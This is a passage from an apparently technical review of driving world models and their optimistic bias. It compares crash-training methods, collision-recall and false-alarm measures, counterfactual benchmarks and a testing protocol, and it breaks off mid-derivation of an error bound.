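This loss addresses the most common failure in the dashcam test, where the imagined car stopped or turned away by itself. It can't prevent the other failures, because a model can keep the car exactly on its path and still make a cyclist disappear.

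### The Risk Foreseeing Benchmark

To measure optimistic bias, Yan and colleagues built a benchmark of 450 clips, each with a three-second unsafe path. Three scores compare the predicted grids with reference grids. Each score divides the number of cubes the two grids share by the number that either contains, so 100% is a perfect match. The first score covers the whole scene. The second, which the researchers call failure IoU, counts only occupied cubes in the zone around the car's future path, where the obstacle should be. The third averages the overlap for each of the other road users, so it falls when they vanish from the prediction.

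| World model | Whole scene | Zone around the path | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOME | 21.0% | 14.2% | 8.8% |
| I²-World | 30.9% | 21.4% | 14.2% |
| AD-R1 | 40.2% | 45.9% | 25.1% |

AD-R1 builds on I²-World, so comparing those two is most informative. AD-R1's score around the path is more than double I²-World's. Its score for other road users is still low, but on this measure even a small position error greatly lowers the score for a small object. If a pedestrian two cubes wide is predicted 40 centimetres too far to one side, the prediction scores only 33%.

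These percentages don't measure collision recall, the share of real collisions that the model also predicts. An overlap of 46% can't be used to work out in how many of the 450 clips the model would have predicted a crash. Because every clip is unsafe, the benchmark also can't measure how often the model predicts a crash on a harmless path.

The benchmark and the training data also appear to come from the same generator. The supplement describes both in its section on the synthetic dataset, and ordinary nuScenes driving could not have supplied 450 crashes with reference grids. AD-R1 had therefore trained on the same style of path and the same non-reactive traffic as the benchmark, while DOME and I²-World had trained only on safe driving. Yan and colleagues keep the 450 benchmark clips separate from the training clips but do not state whether the two sets come from different streets. The result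 shows that the model learned what the generator produces, but not whether it can predict a real crash, because the benchmark contains none.

### What AD-R1 changed in the policy

The best evidence that optimistic bias matters is what happens to a policy trained on biased predictions. Yan and colleagues started from DiffusionDrive, an imitation-trained policy that produces a path by removing noise from a random one. They refined it with GRPO and changed one part of the system at a time:

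| World model used for refinement | PDM score |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 88.1 |
| I²-World, trained only on safe driving | 85.3 |
| With synthetic failures added | 89.1 |
| With gating and fidelity loss as well | 89.3 |
| With the rewards measured from the predicted grid as well | 89.8 |

Training inside the unmodified world model lowered the policy's score by 2.8 points. Adding synthetic failures turned that loss into a gain of 1.0 point, a larger effect than all the later changes combined. Yan and colleagues report only the total score for the run with the unmodified model, so it is unclear whether additional crashes caused the drop.

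The proportion of synthetic data matters too. With 10% the policy scored 88.2, hardly more than without any refinement. With 50% it scored 87.4, which is worse than leaving it alone. Yan and colleagues explain this by the simplified physics, which made predictions of the overall scene less accurate. False alarms could be another reason, but they did not measure them. (In the supplement's version of this comparison, the row without synthetic data combines DOME's benchmark scores with the driving score of the I²-World run, so it overstates the improvement in prediction.)

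The separate terms of the PDM score show what the refined policies learned. ReCogDrive appears three times here, because its developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning in a simulator with non-reactive traffic:

| Policy | No collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 98.2 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 82.2 | 88.1 |
| DiffusionDrive with AD-R1 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 84.8 | 89.8 |
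| ReCogDrive, imitation only | 98.1 | 94.7 | 94.2 | 80.9 | 86.5 |
| ReCogDrive, its own reinforcement learning | 97.9 | 97.3 | 94.9 | 87.3 | 90.8 |
| ReCogDrive with AD-R1 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 94.8 | 87.5 | 91.9 |

For DiffusionDrive, the collision score rose by only 0.3 points, or about 36 of the 12,000 test scenes, and time to collision did not improve. Roughly half of the gain in PDM score came from staying on the road, two-fifths from making more progress and a tenth from avoiding collisions. These shares are inexact because scene averages don't combine exactly in the PDM formula. The improvement is useful, but it does not support the claim in the paper's conclusion that the method drastically reduces safety violations.

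The ReCogDrive results are more encouraging. AD-R1 started from the imitation-only version of ReCogDrive and improved its score by 5.4 points. The 1.1-point gain that Yan and colleagues report is relative to the version trained with ReCogDrive's own reinforcement learning in the simulator. That training had slightly lowered the collision score, from 98.1 to 97.9. AD-R1 raised it to 98.7, a gain of about 100 scenes over the simulator-trained version, with almost the same progress. This is the paper's strongest evidence that imagined crashes can teach a policy to avoid collisions. However, neither the test traffic nor the traffic in the synthetic crashes reacts to the car.

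### Learning from real accidents

The Wisconsin researchers trained their model on real accidents instead. They call it a neutral world model, meaning one that is biased towards neither safe nor dangerous outcomes. This video model takes one front-camera frame and the car's planned path, and generates 25 frames covering four seconds.

The training set contains 6,194 crash clips and 1,745 uneventful clips from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam videos, and 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes. Turning clips were rare, so each appears five times. With these repeats, 41% of the training samples contain a crash, about twice the share of synthetic failures in AD-R1.

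Real videos show how people react and what happens on impact, but they don't record the car's movements. The researchers had to estimate each path from the images, using one network to estimate distances and another program to track the camera. The actions that the model learns to link to crashes are therefore approximate. If the estimated speed is 10% too high for a car doing 50 km/h, the estimated path is almost 3 metres too long after two seconds, which can be the difference between stopping in time and hitting the car ahead.

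The training loss also needed adjusting, because a pedestrian who fills 1% of the picture contributes only about 1% of an ordinary picture error. The researchers give extra weight to the areas inside the boxes drawn around road users:

weight at each point = 1 + normalised box value

The box value is high inside the boxes and near zero elsewhere, but the normalisation, as printed, makes the extra weight small. If boxes cover 1% of the picture throughout a clip, the average extra weight inside them is at most about 4%. If they cover 0.1%, it is at most 13%. The researchers compared the model with and without this loss only on how accurately generated road users followed prescribed movements. The loss improved accuracy, more for pedestrians than for vehicles. They did not test its effect on predicted collisions, for which the accident videos probably matter far more.

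On the 100 accident scenes, the neutral model generated a collision in 86% of cases when its prediction started half a second before impact, against 9% for Vista and 12% for GEM. Viewers judged the videos without knowing which model had made them. The researchers also started the predictions 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds before impact, and recall for Vista and GEM stayed low at every starting point. The earlier starts matter most to a designer, because a policy learns to avoid a crash only if the model predicts it while there is still time to act. A car doing 50 km/h is only 7 metres from impact when half a second remains, and it needs about 12 metres to stop even with hard braking.

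The path given to the model may also reveal that a crash is coming. The model receives the path as four positions, at about 0.8, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.3 seconds into the clip. When the prediction starts half a second before the crash, all four positions come after the crash. When it starts two seconds before, the last two still do. A car that hits something usually stops short or gets knocked sideways, so its recorded path can contain a trace of the crash. The researchers smooth the paths, which blurs this trace but may not remove it. A model trained on thousands of accidents could learn to recognise it. Vista and GEM received the same paths, but their training included hardly any crashes from which to learn the connection. A policy's planned path contains no such trace, because the policy doesn't plan to crash. Repeating the test with paths that continue at the speed before the impact would show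 how much of the 86% remains without this clue.

A model trained on so many accidents might also generate crashes in ordinary driving. The researchers therefore measured the false collision rate, the share of collision-free clips for which the model generates a collision. On 50 uneventful clips from MM-AU, the rate was 8% for the neutral model and 2% for each of the others. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1%. The neutral model therefore does not generate a crash from all dashcam footage. But the 8% rate comes from only four clips, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%. Even a rate of 8% would mean one false crash for every 50 seconds of footage, which matters a great deal because real crashes are so rare.

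### Reckless driving in a simulator

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) uses real video to train its world model on how the world looks, and the CARLA simulator to train it on the consequences of bad driving. The training set has 4 million clips of unlabelled driving video from around the world, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM and 88,000 from CARLA. About half of the CARLA clips show hazardous driving.

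To produce these, a competent rule-based driver controls the simulated car for one second, and a reckless program takes over for the next four. It turns towards a random angle, forces a lane change, or switches off the brakes and applies full throttle to run into the car ahead. Unlike in AD-R1's edited recordings, the simulator calculates the impact, and the exact path is known.

To guard against false alarms, Yang and colleagues also hide the planned path in half of the NAVSIM clips during training, so that the model learns to predict normal driving from the images alone. They never hide it in the CARLA clips, so the model sees reckless driving only together with the path that caused it. This should make the model less likely to predict reckless driving without such a path.

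Training on the simulated clips made ReSim follow paths more accurately in real scenes. On 540 samples from a Waymo dataset not used in training, the error between the requested path and the path visible in the video was 0.86, compared with 1.18 without simulated data and 1.89 for Vista. Real video scored 0.58, which is the measurement error. Those samples used the paths of good drivers. To test the paths of bad drivers, 15 people compared videos from the three models in 600 judgements, and ReSim received the most votes for both realism and following the path.

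Neither test counts collisions, and Yang and colleagues report no collision recall or false collision rate. They show individual scenes in which the model correctly predicts that the car leaves the road, but also failures, including a car that drives through a parapet and objects that change while out of view. It is therefore uncertain how well crash prediction learned in CARLA carries over to realistic streets.

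### Choosing between two paths

Both teams tested whether better predictions help a system choose between paths. They picked NAVSIM scenes in which one driving policy succeeds and another fails, let the world model generate the future for each path, and scored the two videos. The scenes and policies differ, so only comparisons within a test are meaningful:

| Choice of path | ReSim test, 300 scenes | Neutral model test, 200 scenes |
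|---|---|---|
| Using Vista's predictions | 59.2 | 63.7 |
| Using the new model | 74.1 | 78.3 |
| Always the better path | 94.2 | 95.9 |

If the failing paths scored close to zero, the neutral model picked the right path in roughly four out of five scenes and Vista in two out of three. Random choice would be right in half, because the researchers chose 100 scenes for each policy. Some of the remaining errors may come from the scoring method, which detects road users in the generated video and estimates how close the car comes to them. It doesn't check whether the car leaves the road, which can also make a path fail in NAVSIM.

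ReSim without simulated data reached 69.7, so the reckless CARLA clips added 4.4 points, or a better choice in about 14 of the 300 scenes. Yang and colleagues scored both versions' videos with the same separate network, which had learned from CARLA's record of collisions and other violations. They also tried averaging the two proposed paths without a world model. This scored 66.8, which is better than choosing between the paths with predictions from Vista, a biased world model.

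The researchers also tested the neutral model on real sensor data. In Wisconsin, a person drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, which an assistant pulled across the road. They ran six trials, in dry and snowy conditions, and in three the dummy came from behind a parked vehicle. The researchers later took ten moments from each trial and had the model compare the path the driver had taken with an alternative. Before the dummy moved, the right choice was to continue, and the alternative was to brake. Once it was crossing, the right choice was to brake.

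Vista chose correctly at all 30 moments before the crossing but at only 30% of those during it. The neutral model, which had not trained on any data from this van, was right at 90% of the moments before the crossing and all of those during it. Its three mistakes all came at the last moment before the dummy moved, when it braked slightly too early, which is the less dangerous kind of error.

But the model never controlled the vehicle. The van was moving at only about 7 to 14 km/h before it slowed, and the moments during the crossing occurred after the driver had started to respond. The test therefore shows that the model can recognise a conflict that a person has already noticed, which is easier than predicting one. The 60 moments come from only six crossings, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests.

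These studies have not yet trained a policy inside either video model, in large part because the models are slow. The neutral model takes 23 seconds to generate a video, and ReSim takes two minutes. With eight candidate paths per scene, one pass through NAVSIM's 103,000 training samples would take the neutral model more than 5,000 GPU hours. Yan and colleagues completed ten passes with their occupancy grids in about 190 GPU hours.

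### Which crashes to train on

| Source of crashes | Realism | Control over the car's actions | Risk of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited recordings (AD-R1) | Real streets and traffic, but no reactions and no impact | Exact paths towards any labelled target, mostly gradual drifts | Not measured; traffic that never brakes could raise it |
| Accident videos (neutral model) | Real reactions and impacts, from one camera | One path per accident, estimated from the video | 8% on dashcam clips, at most 1% on nuScenes |
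| Simulator (ReSim) | Calculated impacts and scripted traffic, with artificial pictures | Exact paths, including deliberate crashes | Not measured; half of the simulated clips are safe |

Control over the actions matters more than realistic pictures when training a policy. GRPO compares several paths in the same scene, so the world model has to predict which of them end in a crash. Edited recordings provide direct examples of this, because they show the same street once with the safe path and again with the dangerous one. An accident video shows only what happened, and a model could learn from it that certain scenes end badly whatever the car does. The dummy trials partly ease this concern, since the neutral model did distinguish between braking and driving on.

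Training on edited recordings could instead make the world model predict crashes that wouldn't happen. AD-R1's synthetic paths all bend gradually towards something dangerous, so the model could learn to judge a path by its shape alone, as a learned scoring head can. A designer can prevent this by adding clips of the same drifting paths in places where the road is clear. These clips take almost no work to make and can also be used to measure false alarms directly.

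Only accident videos show how real crashes happen, but there are few of them and the paths driven in them are uncertain. A designer who has labelled three-dimensional recordings should therefore train mainly on edited crashes and keep some real accidents for testing, so that the model can't score well just by learning how the generator works. Without such labels, a simulator is the better source of exact actions, and testing on real accidents is even more important because the simulator's pictures and traffic are artificial.

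## Testing whether imagined violations match real ones

Training on crashes makes a world model predict more of them, but a designer still needs to know how well those predictions match real driving. That means measuring whether the model predicts crashes that really happened, whether it predicts correctly for actions that nobody took, and whether it gets the crash rate right or only ranks dangerous paths below safe ones. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. How much each failure matters depends on whether the designer has encoded safety as a reward or as a constraint.

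### Crashes that happened

Collision recall and the false collision rate measure how well a model predicts recorded outcomes, but they are easy to misread because traffic is partly random. Suppose 100 scenes look equally dangerous two seconds before the outcome, and 30 of them end in a crash. A perfect model would predict a crash in 30% of its imagined futures for each scene. Its recall on the 30 crashes would be only 30%, and its false collision rate on the other 70 scenes would also be 30%. It would predict 9 + 21 = 30 crashes in total, which matches the number that occurred.

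A model is optimistically biased if it predicts too few crashes in total across similar scenes, including those that ended safely, so low recall well before the impact doesn't prove bias. Much less is left to chance half a second before an impact, so chance can't explain the 9% recall that *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* reports for Vista.

To check the total, a designer needs near misses that look like the crashes. The collision-free clips in that study were routine driving and uneventful dashcam footage, so nobody knows how often the neutral world model turns a near miss into a crash.

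### Actions nobody took

A driving log contains one action and one outcome for each moment. If the driver braked for a car pulling out of a side street, the log doesn't show what would have happened if they had accelerated. Collecting more logs doesn't solve this, because the same moment never occurs twice. Comparing moments when drivers braked with moments when they didn't can't fill the gap without being misleading, because drivers who brake have usually seen a reason to.

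Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, separate two kinds of prediction that developers often treat as one:

direct prediction: p(Y | H, a′)

counterfactual prediction: p(Yₐ′ | H, F⁺)

H is the history up to the moment when the action changes, a′ is the alternative action, and Y is the video that follows. F⁺ is the rest of the recording, after the driver's actual action. A direct prediction covers everything that could follow this history if the car accelerated, while a counterfactual prediction covers only this episode, in which the other car is known to have pulled out.

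In theory, a counterfactual prediction takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the state of the world, w, from the whole recording. It includes things the history didn't reveal, such as whether the other driver was about to pull out.
2. Action: replace the recorded action with the alternative.
3. Prediction: run the same world forward.

The two predictions differ only in which worlds they average over:

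direct = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H) dw

counterfactual = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H, F⁺) dw

Suppose cars waiting at this side street pull out 20% of the time. If the direct prediction is correct, the car pulls out in 20% of the imagined videos. In the counterfactual prediction, it pulls out in every video.

A policy in training needs direct predictions because it has to act before it knows what the other driver will do. An investigator needs the counterfactual to determine whether earlier braking would have prevented a particular crash. Given only the history, the world model may simulate an episode in which the other car stayed where it was.

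### Replaying the same world in CARLA

Since real roads can't supply the true outcome of an alternative action, Zhang and colleagues used the CARLA simulator, where the same world can run again. Their benchmark has 186 cases of three types: a vehicle emerges from a side street, a vehicle cuts in, or the vehicle ahead brakes. They ran each case three times:

- The car follows its original path and the event happens. This run is the recording.
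- The car accelerates, slows down or stops, and everything else repeats. This run is the true counterfactual.
- The car takes the same alternative action, but the event never happens.

They then compared each model's video with the last two runs. A score of 1 means the video matches the true counterfactual, 0 means it matches the run without the event, and 0.5 means it is equally similar to both. The table shows scores from one of the two image-comparison networks they used; the other gave similar results.

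| World model and cases | Direct prediction | With evidence from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Vista, all cases | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Vista, side street | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| DrivingWorld, all cases | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| DrivingWorld, side street | 0.25 | 0.74 |

To produce the last column, Zhang and colleagues estimated the distance of every pixel in the recording and moved the resulting coloured points to where they would appear to a camera on the alternative path. The world model filled in only what the recording didn't show. Neither model needed retraining. When they used evidence from half a second earlier, the scores fell to about 0.4. The improvement therefore depends on having evidence from the right moment, not just on having more pixels.

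The low direct scores show that these models can't yet answer counterfactual questions about a recorded drive, but they don't show that the models are bad at direct prediction. In the side-street cases, the history doesn't show whether the vehicle will emerge, so even a perfect direct prediction would often leave it waiting. Both models also learned from real video, which puts them at a disadvantage on CARLA's artificial images.

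The benchmark's main limit is that it covers only one second after the action changes, during which the other road users follow a script. Zhang and colleagues chose this window because drivers take about a second to react. Over longer periods, the recording becomes misleading, because a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down, for example, keeps walking. The benchmark therefore couldn't test the tight gap in the left-turn example, which depends on several seconds of movement and on whether the oncoming driver brakes. It also doesn't test swerves, since the alternative actions change only the car's speed along its original path. Finally, the scores measure image similarity, and two similar images can differ in whether the cars touch.

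*ReactDrive* (2026) uses a longer horizon, generating 4.8 seconds of video for both recorded and altered paths. It also includes a human study of whether the other road users react as people expect. The longer horizon covers the period in which reactions matter, but human judgement is a weaker reference than a replay of the same world.

### Ranking and rate

GRPO compares candidate paths within one scene, so it mainly needs the world model to rank them correctly, whereas a cost budget needs the predicted rate to be correct. Suppose three paths really end in a collision in 10%, 5% and 1% of cases, and the model predicts 2%, 1% and 0.2%. The ranking is right, so a policy trained only to avoid collisions would learn to prefer the third path. But with a budget of 2%, all three would appear acceptable, when only the third is.

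The distinction is less clear when the reward includes progress. GRPO then compares total scores, so a model that underestimates every collision risk by the same factor can still cause a fast, dangerous path to score higher than a slow, safe one, as happens in the left-turn example.

### The left turn with a faulty world model

In that example, taking the tight gap saves 6 seconds and in reality ends in a collision once in 10,000 attempts. The budget allows 1 collision in 100,000 turns, so with a correct model the car takes the gap in 10% of turns.

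Now suppose the world model has a collision recall of 20% and never predicts a false collision. It estimates the risk of the tight gap at 1 in 50,000, so the policy can take the gap in half of all turns and still appear to be exactly on budget. Its real collision rate is 5 in 100,000, five times the budget.

A designer who looked only at the Lagrange multiplier would miss this and think the policy had become more careful. The multiplier settles around 60,000 points per collision with a correct model, but around 300,000 when the model has 20% recall, because each predicted collision then stands for five real ones.

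A fixed penalty fails differently. Suppose the designer chose 100,000 points, which is safe under a correct model because the break-even value is 60,000. The policy sees an expected penalty of:

100,000 × recall ÷ 10,000 = 10 × recall

Taking the gap scores higher than waiting when the expected penalty is less than the 6 points saved, so the policy switches from always waiting to always going once recall falls below 60%.

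| Collision recall | Turns in which the constrained policy goes | Its real collisions per 100,000 turns | Turns in which the policy with the fixed penalty goes | Its real collisions per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 80% | 12.5% | 1.25 | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 20% | 2 | 100% | 10 |
| 20% | 50% | 5 | 100% | 10 |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10 |

As recall falls, the constraint gets worse gradually, while the penalty works perfectly until recall drops below a threshold, then fails completely. Gaps of different sizes would make the penalty's failure less abrupt. A larger penalty also leaves more room for error. With the penalty of 2.1 million seconds calculated earlier from the value of the lives lost, the car would keep waiting until recall fell below about 3%.

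### A million clips with 100 collisions

False collisions cause the opposite problem, and because real crashes are so rare, even a low false collision rate produces far more false alarms than correct predictions. Take a million clips, of which 100 contain a real collision, and a model with 60% recall and a 1% false collision rate:

- It predicts 60 of the 100 real collisions.
- It also predicts a collision in 1% of the other 999,900 clips, or 9,999.
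- Of its 10,059 predicted collisions, 60 are real, which is about 0.6%.
- The predicted collision rate is about 1%, while the real one is 0.01%, so the prediction is 100 times too high.

If the false collision rate is the same whatever the car does, even a policy that always waits has a predicted collision rate of about 1%, which is 1,000 times the left-turn budget. No policy appears to meet the limit, so the multiplier rises until it reaches its cap. If some actions, probably including standing still, cause fewer false collisions than others, the policy learns to prefer them whether or not they are safer.

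False alarms affect GRPO less when they are equally common on every path, because they cancel out on average. But with about 167 false alarms for each correctly predicted collision, training needs a very large number of groups before the real difference between paths is detectable.

In principle, a designer can correct the predicted rate:

real rate = (predicted rate − false collision rate) ÷ (recall − false collision rate)

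In the example, this gives (1.0059% − 1%) ÷ (60% − 1%) = 0.01%, the true collision rate. But the result is very sensitive to the false collision rate. If that rate is really 1.01%, a designer who still uses 1% gets an answer almost three times the true rate. Testing a million collision-free clips would measure the false collision rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, which is as large as the collision rate itself. At 23 seconds per video, the neutral world model would need about 6,400 GPU hours for that test.

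The correction is therefore practical only when the false collision rate is close to or below the real collision rate. Here, the false collision rate would have to fall to about 6 in 100,000 for half of the predicted collisions to be real.

### Checking the odds with one real future per scene

A recorded scene has only one outcome, so it can't show whether a predicted probability is right. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines many scenes. For each recording, a world model generates 16 futures, and the benchmark ranks the real value of a quantity, such as the gap to the vehicle ahead, among the 16 imagined values. If the model's probabilities are right, the real value is equally likely to take any of the 17 ranks, so it should fall outside the range of imagined values in 2 out of 17 cases, or 11.8%.

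Liu and colleagues tested 11 video models on 200 recordings from US cities. Each model received up to two seconds of front-camera video and generated the next six seconds. The researchers measured the gap to the vehicle ahead, the positions of neighbouring and oncoming vehicles, and the car's progress. They also passed the real video through each model's encoder and decoder before measuring it, to avoid mistaking image artefacts for prediction errors.

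All 11 models failed the test. The real value lay outside the range of the 16 imagined values in 28% of cases for the best model, Orbis 2, in 51% for Vista and in 61% for the worst, DriveLaW-Video. Some models' imagined futures were too similar to each other, and others were biased in one direction. Vista tended to place the vehicle ahead too close, while Epona tended toward the more dangerous error of placing it too far away. DreamerAD builds on Epona, so its developers should check whether it still has this bias after the additional training on NAVSIM.

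When a world model's imagined futures are too similar, it can greatly underestimate how often rare events happen. Suppose the size of a gap is normally distributed, and the gap is small enough to cause a collision once in 10,000 times. A model with the right average but a standard deviation only 70% of the real one would predict that collision about once in 19 million times. Its imagined rollouts would then include almost no such collisions, even though the error may be barely noticeable in ordinary driving.

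The problem occurs even in short rollouts. When Liu and colleagues compared whole sequences instead of single values, the excess of unusual real outcomes appeared within 0.4 seconds for all but one of the models.

Their test has limits for a designer who trains policies. It doesn't count collisions, and 16 futures are far too few to estimate the probability of one. The models also predicted the car's own motion, where the largest errors occurred. In an imagined rollout the policy controls that motion, so the error could be smaller if the model follows the path it is given.

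Passing the test wouldn't be enough either, because a model could ignore the scene, draw its gaps at random from those in similar recordings, and still get the odds right on average. Liu and colleagues therefore measured whether each model predicted better than such random draws. Nine did, but Vista and one other model did worse.

### Do results in a world model predict real driving?

Several developers have compared how policies perform in a world model and in reality. In the most relevant comparison, the carmaker Xiaomi tested six versions of its driving policy in the world model and in real vehicles (Xiaomi Auto World Model Team, 2026, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*). The versions ranked in the same order in both tests for hazardous lane changes (correlation −0.88) and for late braking (−0.84).

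The team doesn't explain why the correlations are negative. Presumably one test used a score that rises with better driving, and the other counted failures. A more serious problem is the small sample of six versions, which gives approximate 95% confidence intervals of −0.24 to −0.99 for the first correlation and −0.09 to −0.98 for the second. The company was also evaluating its own model, and it reported no collision rates from either test. The results support using the world model to choose between versions of a policy, but not to estimate how often one of them would crash.

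*X-World 1.6* (2026), a report on another driving world model, says that internal road testers noticed improvements after training in the model, but it gives no figures.

Robotics provides a clearer example of a correct ranking with the wrong rates. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) compares four robot policies, from barely trained to fully trained, on opening and closing drawers:

| Policy | Success in the world model | Success in reality |
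|---|---|---|
| Barely trained | 13.9% | 0% |
| Second | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| Third | 58.3% | 79.7% |
| Fully trained | 69.4% | 87.1% |

Imagined and real success rates rank the policies in the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. But the first policy never succeeds in reality, while it succeeds in one in seven imagined attempts. The fully trained policy fails in 31% of imagined attempts and 13% of real ones. A designer who used the imagined failure rate in a budget would therefore underestimate failures for the first policy and overestimate them for the fully trained one. The real figures came from separate trials, so different starting positions may explain part of the difference.

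In two other robot studies, policies scored higher in the world model than in reality. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found a strong correlation between model and real results on four tasks, with 20 starting positions each, but scores were slightly higher in the model. The starting positions came from the same distribution as the model's training data, which made the test easier for the model. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that its model matched the real ranking of policies better than an earlier model did, but both models overestimated how well the policies performed. It used only five real attempts for each policy on each task.

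For driving, researchers have more often compared tests on recorded data with closed-loop simulation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that scores from NAVSIM's two-stage test, whose second stage uses shifted views, correlated strongly with eight-second closed-loop results in the nuPlan simulator. Distance from the human path showed almost no correlation with those results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared NAVSIM's PDM score with driving scores in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. Policies with higher PDM scores generally drove better, but some pairs ranked in the opposite order because the tests weight safety and progress differently. The paper found no correlation between distance from the human path and driving scores across seven methods.

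Scores on recorded data seem to predict driving performance least well in dangerous situations. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a test on 28 kinds of safety-critical event in which policies with better scores on recorded data did not reliably do better. The best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner.

These correlations compare whole policies, averaged over many scenes. GRPO needs a world model to rank several paths correctly within one scene, and none of the correlations shows that it can. Realistic traffic isn't sufficient evidence either. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) found that a traffic model could score well for realism and still be poorly suited to training a policy.

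Agreement can also break down when the policy changes. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may give inaccurate results for one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. Reinforcement learning pushes policies toward such errors, because a path that crashes in reality but scores well in the model is treated as an improvement. Xiaomi's comparison would be more informative if it reported results for policies trained inside the world model separately.

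### When the test shares the training score

DreamerAD's reward model learned from NAVSIM's scoring rules, and Yang and colleagues then evaluated the finished policy by its NAVSIM scores. The training and test drives are different, so the policy couldn't score well just by memorising the training drives. But training and testing use largely the same rules, and both assume that other traffic repeats its recorded movements, so the scores can't reveal mistakes in the shared rules or in that assumption.

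For example, under the rule that ignores rear-end collisions, a policy that brakes hard for no reason can keep a perfect collision score in both training and testing, even though it would cause crashes on a real road.

DreamerAD's results therefore show that a policy can learn NAVSIM's rules by practising in imagination, but not that the imagined violations match real ones. Yang and colleagues got a good result with a fifth of the reward data, and they take this as evidence that the reward model had learned the essential differences between good and bad driving. But a reward model that had learned only how NAVSIM assigns points would produce the same result.

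AD-R1's crash benchmark has a related weakness, since the same generator apparently produced the crashes for both training and testing. The most circular test would measure a policy's collision rate in the world model where it trained. If the model never predicts a certain kind of crash, the policy gets no training signal to avoid it, and the test can't detect it.

To avoid this, designers should use a test with different rules, different traffic and preferably different data. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) tests a single trained camera-based policy on six benchmarks, without tuning it for individual benchmarks. That makes it much harder to do well by learning one scoring formula. This policy learned only by imitation, but the same kind of testing would suit policies trained in a world model. Designers who train a policy on NAVSIM labels should at least test it in a closed-loop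 simulator with traffic that reacts.

### A test protocol

Before opening the test data, the designer should finalize the violation detector, its thresholds and the measures to report. Liu and colleagues developed their measuring program on 60 drives, froze it, then tested the models on 200 others. This prevents anyone from adjusting the thresholds until the results look good. The designer should also have people check a sample of the detector's decisions, since the detector's errors would otherwise look like errors in the world model.

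The tests themselves can then follow this order:

1. **Held-out crashes.** Use crashes from a source that supplied no training data, including some real ones. Start the prediction at several times before impact and generate many futures from each start. Continue the car's path at its speed before the impact, so that the path doesn't give the crash away.
2. **Near misses.** Add scenes that looked similar but ended safely. Weight the crashes and near misses by how often each occurs on the road, then compare the predicted number of crashes with the real number.
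3. **Ordinary driving.** Measure the false collision rate on enough clips to compare it with the cost budget. If the budget is 1 in 100,000, a test on 100 clips is of almost no use, even if it produces no false collisions.
4. **Matched replays.** Run the same simulated scene several times with different actions, as Zhang and colleagues did, and include swerves. Use reactive traffic for anything longer than about a second. Report how often the world model puts two paths from the same scene in the right order.
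5. **Closed-course trials.** Move a soft dummy across the road in exactly the same way several times, and have the test vehicle brake in some runs and continue in others. In the Wisconsin trials, the driver took only one action at each moment, so the result of the alternative was an assumption. A soft dummy allows the team to record both outcomes.

The designer should report results separately for each type of violation. Suppose a test contains 90 rear-end collisions, of which the model predicts 90%, and 10 collisions with pedestrians, of which it predicts 20%. The overall recall is 83%, even though the model misses eight of the ten collisions with pedestrians. Leaving the road, running a red light and driving against traffic also need separate figures, because a model that predicts vehicle movements well may still get lane markings or signals wrong.

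Results also need to be broken down by time before impact. For a car travelling at 50 km/h, recall a second or more before impact matters more than recall just before it, which is usually higher but comes when braking can only make the collision less severe. The designer should measure recall up to the full length of the rollouts used in training.

The designer has to repeat these tests after each policy update, even if the world model hasn't changed. Suppose the old policy has 100 crashes, and the world model predicts 80 of them. If training removes exactly those 80, the new policy has 20 crashes left and the world model predicts none of them, so its recall has fallen from 80% to zero. Recall on the original test set would still be 80%, so the designer has to collect new crashes from the updated policy, in a reactive simulator or on a closed course, and measure recall on those.

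## Handling world-model error in training and on the road

Testing shows how often the world model is wrong about crashes, but reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse by steering the policy towards dangerous shortcuts whose crashes the model fails to predict. Developers can limit the damage by keeping the policy close to situations well covered by the model's training data, penalizing uncertainty, or checking each action while the car is driving. None of these methods reliably catches errors that the model's output gives no sign of.

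### How training exploits the model

Suppose the policy samples 64 candidate paths for the van scene. Ten of them squeeze past and would really hit the van, but they also make the most progress. A world model with 90% collision recall misses each of these crashes with a probability of 10%. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

In about two-thirds of such scenes, the highest-scoring path is therefore a crash, and training makes that path more likely, which is called model exploitation. Random misses do limited harm because similar paths lose points in other scenes, but systematic misses are worse. For example, if the model always misses white vans against a bright sky, the policy can learn to drive at them.

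A policy can exploit a world model that has no optimistic bias. If the model predicts as many false crashes as it misses real ones, its total is correct, but the policy learns to avoid actions that lead to the false crashes and shifts towards actions that lead to the missed ones. The model then underestimates the trained policy's collision rate, even though it was right on average before the policy was trained.

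Systems that keep driving in a simulator can correct this, because the policy tries the shortcut there and crashes. AD-R1 and DreamerAD don't, so their training loops can't detect when a maneuver that succeeds in the world model would actually cause a crash.

### A bound on the error

A calculation shows how accurate a world model must be before a designer can trust its collision rate. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's predicted distribution for the next step is within total variation e of the true distribution.

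Let P(k) be the probability of a collision within H steps when the world model supplies the first k steps and reality supplies the rest. P(0) is then the real probability and P(H) the imagined one. P(k) and P(k + 1) differ in a single step, so they can't be more than e apart. Adding up the H differences gives:

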